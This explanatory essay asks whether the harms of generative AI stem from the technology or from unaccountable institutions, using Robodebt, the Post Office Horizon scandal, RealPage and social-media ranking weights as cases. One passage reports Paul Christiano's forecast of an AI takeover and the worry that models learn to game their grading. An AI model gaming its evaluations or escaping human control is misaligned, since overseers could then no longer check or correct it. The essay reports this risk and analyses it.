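# The "everything was already AI" argument: do the harms of generative AI come from the technology or from unaccountable tech institutions?

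## What the argument says and where it comes from

According to the "everything was already AI" argument, the harms that people now blame on generative AI are older than the technology. Social media feeds were steering their users before chatbots could flatter them. Automated systems were already making decisions that nobody would explain, and customers disputing a bill with a large company often had nobody to take their complaint to. On this view, the fault lies with institutions that escape responsibility for the systems they build and run. Opponents reply that generative models do harm that no earlier system could do.

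"Everything was already AI" is the title of a 102-minute video essay that the economist Cahal Moran, who publishes as Unlearning Economics, released on 9 January 2026. His reference list, a useful guide to the tradition behind the phrase, includes Herbert Simon on artificial intelligence, Dan Davies on "the industrialisation of decision making", Nathan Tankus on the stock market as a "conventional wisdom processor" and Ed Zitron's case against generative AI. Much of this thinking is older than ChatGPT, and the writers do not all agree on what organisations and language models have in common.

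Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or video. Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, which developers train to predict text. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A ranking system decides which existing posts or videos a user sees, and in what order. Companies commonly set it to optimise engagement, meaning that it favours posts or videos likely to make people click, watch, reply or return. Platforms also rely on automated moderation, in which classifiers and matching tools remove, demote or restrict content and accounts.

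Ranking and moderation systems are AI in the ordinary technical sense, so the phrase "everything was already AI" is literally true of feeds. It becomes a theory when people apply it to companies, ministries and markets.

An organisation is accountable for a decision when a person or body has to explain it, others can make them change it, and whoever made it faces consequences if it was bad. An organisation can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a platform may explain a ban in detail but offer no appeal, or pay a fine for a decision it never explains.

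### Organisations as information processors

The oldest strand of the argument comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), who helped to found artificial intelligence as a field and won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations. Simon argued that people cannot process all the information in their complex environment, so they "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Institutions extend this limited capacity by gathering knowledge from many people and directing attention to the parts of a problem that need it. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi build on Simon in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), where they describe markets and bureaucracies in these terms. A price compresses many facts about production into one number, and a census category does something similar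 to a population. They call such a summary a coarse-graining because it keeps some features of a thing and discards the rest.

Discarding detail can hurt people. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago. To trade grain nationally, merchants needed a few standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The grades were crude, and the owners of the grain elevators profited by mixing good grain with poor until the blend qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt that the owners were robbing them, but they struggled to organise because the scheme looked technical and its unfairness was hard to explain. Someone could make the same complaint today about a credit score or a social media feed. The comparison is persuasive because the mechanisms are alike, whether or not anyone calls them "AI".

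Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) to companies, treated organisations as artificial intelligences that can reach decisions their members don't intend. Dan Davies revived the idea in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), where he also describes the "accountability sink", an arrangement in which a procedure determines the decision and nobody an affected person can reach has the power to change it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) cites Davies for the example of central banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, which looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market, to which they gave little attention. That trouble set off the crisis without any central banker having to intend it.

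The most exact version of the idea comes from a computer scientist, Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, which is also on Moran's list. Kuipers argues that corporations meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation has goals, makes plans and spends resources on them. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the minds and skills of its staff, and it draws inferences partly through business processes. Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 shows that a corporation is also distinct from even its most powerful member. Kuipers thought corporations deserved the worry that people directed at hostile robots, a risk he judged very small.

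Kuipers acknowledges that the likeness has limits. A corporation has no consciousness, so social pressure cannot make it feel the shame and guilt that restrain people from behaving badly within the law. People can also create corporations easily, split and merge them, and set up dummy ones to hide who is responsible. But Kuipers rejects the common belief that American law compels companies to put profit above everything. Directors may consider employees, customers and the community if they can justify this by the long-term interests of shareholders. If he is right, a company that treats people as obstacles is following a policy that its directors could change.

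The economist DeLong (2025) stretches the category further in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, counting markets, ideologies, corporations and professions as "algorithmic social technologies".

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the comparison in the other direction, likening AI to an organisation. In a *New Yorker* essay that Schneier (2023) quotes at length in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, he asked how to keep AI from becoming another version of McKinsey, the management consultancy. Chiang argued that even an entirely obedient program that kept checking it had understood its instructions could do as much harm as McKinsey, because companies would use it in ways that make other people's lives worse. A more scrupulous program would not help, since most companies would prefer one that puts shareholder value first. On this account, the danger comes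 from the companies that buy the program. The argument assumes that nothing outside the market, such as a law, stops them from buying the ruthless version.

### Language models as a social technology

Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue for continuity on different grounds in their 2025 *Science* article. They deny that large models are intelligent agents and describe an LLM as a statistical summary of an enormous body of human writing. On their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They therefore think large models should be compared with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered.

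Moran lists both this article and Kuipers's paper, but the two disagree about what counts as an agent. Kuipers groups corporations with AI because he thinks corporations are agents with goals. Farrell and his co-authors group language models with markets and bureaucracies because they think none of these is an agent, and that people who talk as if they were are repeating an old storytelling habit. If Kuipers is right, it is reasonable to fear an artificial agent that escapes its makers' control, but people have aimed that fear at the wrong target. If Farrell and his co-authors are right, the fear rests on a mistake about what the technology is, and the pressing questions are who owns the models, who gains and who loses. They were writing in March 2025 and allowed that future systems might be more like agents. Models that use tools to pursue a task for hours fit their description less well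 than a chatbot does.

The comparison with markets and print isn't meant to reassure either, because those earlier social technologies did damage that other institutions had to contain. Editors, peer review and libel law limited the harm from print, while deposit insurance and a securities regulator limited the harm from markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these checks took long, deliberate effort and that people had to keep revising them.

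Farrell and Shalizi also warn that AI is "not just one of the social technologies of the past". Engineers often cannot tell which features of its input an LLM keeps and which it discards, whereas a Chicago farmer could at least find out what the grades were. Statistical models also gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who say that public officials use odd cases to refine their understanding of a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence.

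These contrasts separate human bureaucracy from machine learning, and they apply to a modern feed or moderation system about as well as to a chatbot. Two other contrasts separate generative models from the systems that came just before them. First, a user can instruct an LLM in ordinary language and get something that did not exist before. Second, companies can afford to retrain ranking models often, while the largest LLMs cost so much to train that developers update them at long intervals, so ranking models adapt to their users faster.

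### What the wider use of "AI" gains and loses

Calling a ministry or a market an AI lets people apply two centuries of experience with prices, files and statistics to a technology that its makers like to present as unprecedented. It also makes it harder for a company to pass off an old failure as the unforeseeable effect of a new machine.

Using "AI" broadly enough to include corporations obscures differences between corporations and software. One difference is legal. As Kuipers points out, people can sue a corporation and the state can prosecute it. Nobody can sue or prosecute a language model, so a claimant has to find the company behind it. The analogy is therefore weakest on accountability, the subject that critics of the industry most want it to explain. Another difference is that a corporation consists of people, any of whom may object, stall or refuse. Kuipers hoped that companies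 might learn to draw on the moral sense of their members, but a company that replaces those members with software can no longer do so. He even imagined a financial firm with no human workers or shareholders, and "corporations were already AI" poorly describes the change from an ordinary bank to such a firm.

Others object to the vocabulary. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that the terms people use for computational systems distort understanding and misdirect public concern. The paper criticises talk of superintelligence and rogue synthetic minds, but the same objection could be made to calling the tax office an AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers liken AI to products, platforms or infrastructure and end up with overlapping and often contradictory rules. It also argues that some advanced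 systems are no longer only instruments of institutions but have become centres of power themselves, and that the analogies hide this change.

### Four claims in one phrase

Moran's title covers several different claims. The continuity claim is that the kinds of harm seen with generative AI existed before it. Kuipers and DeLong make versions of this claim about organisations. The economist Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, makes one about platforms, noting that Alexa, Siri and Amazon's web-based algorithms were at work well before LLMs could imitate human conversation. The institutional claim is that these harms come mainly from missing accountability in the organisations that build and deploy the systems. Chiang's essay leans this way. The novelty claim opposes both, holding that generative AI causes kinds of harm that earlier systems did not. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors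 defend it in their account of AI as a centre of power. The amplification claim is an intermediate position, that the harms are old but generative AI makes them so much easier to cause, larger or more personal that it counts as a cause in its own right.

Evidence that the harms of generative AI existed before it does not establish that unaccountable institutions cause them. People suffered lead poisoning from pipes and paint long before anyone put lead in petrol. That history shows that leaded petrol introduced no new kind of injury, but not how much of the blame belongs to the metal and how much to the companies that sold it. Similarly, if feeds and chatbots both manipulate people, the common cause might be that unaccountable companies run both. It might equally be a shared technique. Engineers train both kinds of system towards something measurable (clicks for feeds, approving ratings for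 chatbots) that only partly matches what is good for the user, and a fully accountable company could get the same result from the same method. Or the cause might be what people enjoy. To choose between these explanations, researchers need cases in which the technology stays the same and the accountability differs, or the reverse.

The institutional claim can also be true when the harm is new, so proving that a harm is new does not clear the company that caused it. A company might release a product that injures people in a new way, and it might do so because nobody inside or outside the company had the power to stop the release.

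How similar two harms look depends on how specifically they are described. "Manipulation" covers both a feed that promotes outrage and a chatbot that encourages a delusion over months of conversation, while "a machine that answers each thing a person confides" covers only the chatbot. People who see the harms of generative AI as continuous with older ones tend to prefer the broad description, and people who see them as new tend to prefer the narrow one. Both descriptions can be accurate. The better test is whether the differences between the two cases affect who gets hurt, how badly, or what would prevent it.

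### Where the main voices stand

The fullest case for looking at company power is *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation. The report argues that public debate wastes time on whether a given application is good or bad, and should instead ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power", tied to Microsoft's monopoly and to the business model of the tech economy, is good for society. It finds the same dynamics in the automated systems that banks, employers and courts used before generative AI. Those systems concentrated power among the organisations that deployed them and made it harder for the people affected to contest a decision, or even to know that a machine had contributed to it.

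That record is good evidence for continuity, but it is limited as evidence about causes. Automated systems and powerful deployers usually appear together, so a list of such cases cannot show which of them caused the harm. The AI Now Institute itself grants that AI "introduces new dynamics and accelerants" by entrenching and then increasing existing inequalities of power. It therefore holds both the institutional claim and a form of the amplification claim, and the two are consistent.

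Moran recommends Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as further reading. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, in contrast to the view of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The title makes it easy to mistake them for pure defenders of continuity. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

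Their later position makes the misreading even less plausible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for taking the technology's potential seriously and one for taking seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They criticise company leaders who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and people who treat today's professions and regulations as fixed and expect technology to adapt to them. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they think the interesting question is how to make testing faster and more efficient.

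Like the institutional critics, these three authors believe that institutions decide much of the outcome, but they have a broader set of institutions in mind. They want to reform how whole societies organise knowledge, work and government, and escape from blame at technology companies is only a small part of that. They also attach a condition to the underlying framework. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends it "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. Past experience with markets and bureaucracies would be a much weaker guide after such an event.

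Paul Christiano thinks the danger comes from how AI models are trained. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by takeover he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is one expert's forecast, and no measurement could confirm it in advance, but Christiano has firsthand knowledge of the training method.

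The diagnosis behind the number matters more for the argument about causes. Training rewards a model for a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises the worry that models are learning to game the grading. Farrell and Shalizi describe a similar pattern in China, where senior officials judged provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth, and the administrators found ways to improve the figures. Gaming a target is an old problem in institutions, and to that extent even Christiano's warning has a precedent. He adds that, unlike the provincial administrators, the party gaming the target may become more capable than everyone who checks its work.

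Christiano and the institutional critics overlap on remedies. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets against theft, and identifiable people at identifiable firms would decide whether to pause. They disagree about what accountability could achieve. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. If he is right, a company could be fully accountable to the public and still not know how to build such a system safely.

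## How organisations separate decisions from responsibility

Anyone who blames institutions rather than the technology has to explain how an organisation can hurt large numbers of people while nobody inside it answers for the harm, and how this could happen without generative AI. The best-known attempt is Dan Davies's concept of the accountability sink.

Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on Davies's book, illustrates the idea with a hotel company. An executive cuts cleaning staff to lower the wage bill and improve the accounts. A guest finds the room unready and complains to the desk clerk, who can offer a voucher but cannot hire a cleaner or say when the room will be ready. The executive sees the lower wage bill but never hears about the complaint.

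An accountability sink forms when someone with authority turns a decision into a rule, a budget or a target, which staff or software then apply without any power to alter it. The people it harms can complain only to that staff or software, and their complaints never reach whoever set the rule. Davies regards this last condition as essential, because a sink works only if the affected person's reaction cannot change how the system operates. This protects the executive from blame, but it also stops the company from learning. Even a well-meaning executive will keep a bad staffing level if they never hear about its effects.

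Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this test, the distant executive is accountable for the missing cleaners, and the clerk facing the angry guest is not. The law identifies who should answer for a decision, but making them answer takes an outsider who can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in calling such an outsider a "forum". Examples include courts, parliamentary committees and ombudsmen.

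Organisations can make harmful decisions that no individual obviously made. Davies gives the example of Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about Dominion, a maker of voting machines. Nobody at the network seems to have decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep audience numbers up, and this led to the false stories. Somebody at Fox was still accountable under Davies's own law, because whoever made audience size the overriding goal could have changed it.

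Rigid rules can be useful because a clerk who cannot waive a fee cannot waive it for friends or be bullied into an exception by customers. A rigid rule becomes a sink when the organisation has no way to change it in response to bad results.

### What computers add

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. She and her co-authors returned to them in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

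She called the first barrier "many hands". No one person at a company is in charge of every choice in its software. Several teams write different parts, the product relies on other firms' programs, and the fault may even lie in the hardware. The person who acted just before an accident is often not the one who made the important decision. The second barrier is the "bug". If programmers and their customers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, nobody has to answer for them.

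Blaming the computer is a barrier because once people find one explanation for an injury, they tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet for a shooting death, when the bullet contributes to the death but has no intent. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of an owner but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what their products do.

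Cooper and her co-authors attribute these barriers to the way companies produce software and institutions adopt it, to the mystique around computers, and to an economy in which the industry has flourished, rather than to the nature of software. That supports the institutional claim. They also think machine learning has made the barriers higher. Developers now build on models that other companies have trained, so more people are involved in making each system. Errors have also become easier to excuse. If a company sells a skin-cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94%, it can describe any missed cancer as part of the expected 6% of errors.

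Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system. Its first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

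According to an essay on AIhub, even before an accident, workers near an automated system quietly correct its mistakes, and their employer credits the resulting reliability to the machine. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that companies also shift blame to customers. They cite the notice telling ChatGPT users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information, which leaves verification to the user.

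These all describe a pattern, and a loose enough pattern will fit almost any scandal. Three systems that did not use generative AI provide a harder test of it.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government tried to recover welfare overpayments through a series of programmes known as Robodebt. Officials compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the recipient had declared. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain online. If the recipient did not reply or could not account for the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights under review, according to the Royal Commission's description, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Entitlement, however, depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

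Someone might earn A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and claim benefit for the next 13 with no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one.

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The unemployed person had no income and correctly received A$500. The system wrongly assumes an income of A$1,000, so it calculates that the benefit should have been A$450 lower, which is half of A$900. Over 13 fortnights, it finds an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, when the person owes nothing. Nothing offsets this error in the half of the year when the person worked, because they claimed no benefit then.

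For someone with a steady wage, the average equals the true figure, so the method does no harm. It goes wrong for people who move in and out of work, who are also the people most likely to need unemployment benefit for part of a year.

An Australian Senate report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published under a later government from the opposing party, put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

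The Royal Commission found that the Robodebt scheme went ahead even though people working on the policy had already identified a need to change the law, BTW Media reports. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Tribunals also ruled against income averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But a ruling at that level settled one person's debt and did not bind the government in the next case.

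Robodebt therefore differs from the hotel case because news of the harm reached people who could change the rule, but it had no effect. An accountability sink can persist despite any number of complaints if the organisation treats each one as an isolated case.

The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. The government had announced in November that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cut the affected debts to zero. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June, according to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the debts it had raised.

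Taxpayers bore that cost, and finding out which individuals were responsible took far longer. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government. In March 2026, more than six years after the scheme stopped, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people who had been referred to it. Nissenbaum's concept of "many hands" describes this difficulty in identifying who was responsible well.

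### Horizon

The UK Post Office began installing the accounting software Horizon in its branches in 1999. The Japanese company Fujitsu supplied it after taking over the British firm that developed it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered each sale and payment at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster liable for the difference.

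Errors in the Post Office's Horizon software made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Thousands of others covered the false shortfalls with their own money. In 2025 the public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

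The Horizon case shows every step of an accountability sink. The Post Office had written a rule about shortfalls into its contracts, Horizon applied it, and the sub-postmasters rang a helpline whose staff could not change the accounts. Staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, so the callers did not know there were others they could join forces with. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of faults. They could also alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in its prosecutions without disclosing known bugs.

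The Post Office insisted that the computer was right and blamed the subpostmasters who used it. Elish's crumple zone therefore describes this case better than Nissenbaum's third barrier, in which an organisation blames the computer. The law helped the Post Office, because English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

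A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but most of the others stood until Parliament overturned them by statute in May 2024, a few months after a television drama had made the scandal famous. The Post Office had been the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and a sub-postmaster could get an independent hearing only by risking a criminal trial or paying for a lawsuit.

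### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. Competing landlords supplied private information on the rents their tenants actually paid, lease terms and vacancies. The software suggested a price for each apartment and could update it daily. Landlords could reject the suggestion, but the US Department of Justice alleged in an August 2024 lawsuit that RealPage made it easier to accept than to reject, through a setting that accepted prices automatically and advisers who questioned departures from them.

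White House economists estimated in December 2024 that landlords used RealPage's pricing software for at least a tenth of all American rental homes. They also estimated that tenants in buildings priced by such algorithms paid an average of $70 a month extra as a result. They calculated that figure with an economic model rather than from rent bills. RealPage denies that its software raised rents unlawfully.

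Tenants can usually put pressure on a landlord without a formal complaints process, because they can move to a cheaper building. That pressure weakens when nearby landlords follow rent recommendations from the same software company, RealPage, based on the same pool of private data. RealPage and its customers knew the data was pooled, but tenants saw only the rent, and most of the public learned how the system worked from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica in October 2022. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement with the Justice Department that restricts its use of recent private data and provides for a monitor. The company admitted no wrongdoing, paid no fine to the government, and still sells the software.

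Of the three cases, RealPage fits the theory least well. Building owners could always change the rent, so under Davies's law they remained accountable for it. The leasing agent was in the same position as the hotel clerk. The harm also depended more on software than the harm in Australia did. Competitors have fixed prices for centuries, but they had to meet, agree and trust one another, which thousands of apartment owners would struggle to do every day without software.

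### Was the software a cause?

RealPage raises an objection to the institutional claim. Automation made the scale possible in all three cases, so software was a cause of the harm even without generative AI. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains why scale matters. Automating one more decision takes almost no effort, but a person must review each disputed decision, so an organisation can make decisions much faster than it can answer for them. The American health insurer Cigna reportedly let its doctors reject claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Each patient who disputed a rejection then had to appeal.

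A defender of the institutional claim can reply that Robodebt's error was older than its automation. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the inquiries into the scheme, lists a "Manual Compliance Intervention program" as the first stage, with an online system coming later. Automation repeated the error, but dividing a year's pay into equal parts gives the wrong answer whether a clerk or a computer does it.

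The defender can also argue that the damage from a bad rule depends on how quickly an organisation applies it and how long it continues. Software made Robodebt faster, but the government decided how long to continue it. The scheme ran for about 52 months, roughly 35 of them after the heavy criticism of late 2016. If the government had been obliged to act on that criticism, it could have used the same software and harmed far fewer people.

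This is a good answer, but it weakens the defender's case. If the damage is speed multiplied by duration, neither factor deserves all the blame, and a large enough increase in speed can do great harm before even the most responsive organisation reacts. The two factors are also linked. Horizon lasted as long as it did partly because prosecutors and courts trusted a computer's figures over a shopkeeper's word. The defender's strongest point is that somebody chose to automate the demands for money without expanding the means of contesting them. The Stanford essay likewise concludes that accountability grows only when someone builds it.

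### Can AI destroy accountability itself?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI systems wear down the institutions that hold people to account, even when everyone uses the systems as their makers intended. This reverses the cause and effect in the institutional claim, which holds that unaccountable institutions make AI harmful. Hartzog and Silbey use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and practices of a field such as law, medicine, journalism or higher education, rather than individual courts, hospitals, newspapers or universities.

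Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways in which this happens. First, staff who hand work to a machine lose practice, and those it replaces pass no expertise on to a successor. Second, automation removes the moments at which someone might stop and object. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who declined to pass on a warning of an American missile attack. The warning turned out to be a system error. Third, people deal with software instead of each other and lose the habits of trust and argument that institutions depend on. In a survey they cite, 42% of people who received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy.

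To show what this would mean for the rule of law, they imagine a taxpayer who learns of a $100,000 debt to the government. Officials cannot explain how their AI system arrived at the figure, but assume the system is free of bias and error.

Robodebt recipients struggled to get anyone to act on a mistake in how their debts were calculated, even though the calculation was simple arithmetic and the mistake was easy to understand once explained. An opaque model would make such a mistake harder to find, but Robodebt shows that people can struggle to get a mistake corrected even when the system isn't opaque. Hartzog and Silbey's argument also gives limited support to the view that generative AI is uniquely harmful, because their definition of AI includes facial recognition and automated moderation. Even if they are right, the damage began before chatbots.

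Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with an ideal of how institutions should work, according to the abstract of his reply, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints. Real courts, for instance, leave many people without a lawyer, and imperfect advice from a chatbot may be better for them than no help at all. Hartzog and Silbey grant that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but they don't say how much of the decline they would expect without AI.

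The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, is more sympathetic to their warning but doubts that AI started the decline. He traces the weakening of hierarchy and professional roles to earlier events, such as the revolt of *New York Times* reporters against the paper's opinion editor in 2020. He compares AI to an accelerant on a house that is already burning, which places him near the amplification claim. His evidence is a handful of episodes, and other people would see some of them as examples of accountability, with staff challenging a decision they thought was wrong.

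Nobody has yet measured the long-term effect of AI on institutions, and Hartzog and Silbey argue mainly from theory, examples and short-term studies. A defender of the "everything was already AI" argument can still accept much of their account, because institutional failings can lead to harmful uses of AI, which can then worsen those failings. An organisation that dislikes scrutiny buys a system that spares it from giving reasons. The system replaces the staff who knew the reasons, and later decisions become harder to question. The institution's choice starts this process, as the defender would expect, but reversing that choice may not undo the effects. A new manager can quickly restore the right of appeal, but training people to judge the appeals takes years.

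Horizon is the best evidence for their fear, since the courts that should have checked the Post Office's claims presumed that its computer was reliable. Robodebt ended because tribunal members, lawyers and judges could compare a simple sum with the law and say that it was wrong. If courts and tribunals come to rely on systems their members cannot check, an institution that wants to escape responsibility will face less resistance from outside, and the institutional critics will lose the means they hoped to use to correct it.

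## How feeds optimise for engagement, and what harm that has been shown to do

Robodebt recipients could at least point to a figure and show that it was wrong, but social media users have no figure to dispute and aren't notified that software chose every post they see. Feeds do provide better evidence, because researchers can run experiments on them, which nobody could do with Robodebt or Horizon.

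### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

*News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), by the head of Facebook's News Feed, lists four elements of ranking: the inventory of available stories, signals that might inform the ranking, predictions of what the user will do, and a relevance score for each story. X (2026), formerly Twitter, published code and notes that show the same steps in more detail.

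When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the system gathers posts from accounts the person follows, along with posts from the rest of the platform that resemble what the person has engaged with before. It discards duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model then estimates how likely the person is to react to each remaining post in each of fifteen ways. Most are reactions the company wants, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering. A few, such as muting or reporting the author, signal displeasure.

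The system combines these estimates into one number:

score = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of reaction i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives to that reaction. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the screen, the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Whatever the person does next becomes part of their history, and engineers retrain such models on these records, so each feed influences the data used to produce the next one.

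A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a system ranks two posts for one user, counting only likes and comments, and a like has a weight of 1. One post explains how to claim a refund that many people miss. The other accuses cyclists of ruining the town.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 1 | Score if a comment weighs 30 |
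|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Attack on cyclists | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.58 |

The guide ranks first when a comment counts the same as a like. The posts tie at 0.23 when the weight on comments reaches 3, and above that the angry post ranks first. The user's habits stay the same throughout. The formula counts furious and grateful comments equally, and nobody at the company has written a rule in favour of anger.

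A company can offset this with a negative weight, but the weight may need to be very large. If the user had a 1% chance of reporting the attack on cyclists and no chance of reporting the guide, the weight on a report would have to be below −108 for the guide to rank first again.

Real weights have been just as lopsided. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter was the first major platform to release its formula, in 2023. On a face-value reading in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by the New York University research centre CSMaP, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75.

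X's 2026 notes list the fifteen reactions but not their weights. X supplies a small trained version of its ranking model for outsiders to run, but *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that the training data and the final model are missing. Outsiders can therefore read the equation but can't work out which of two posts would rank higher.

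### Facebook's new weights in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, and would rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers and businesses. It called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site.

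Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Facebook measured the success of the change in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) found that the company's ranking algorithm had already been valuing emoji reactions, including the angry face, at five times a like since 2017.

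The change did much of what Facebook wanted. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the drop in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

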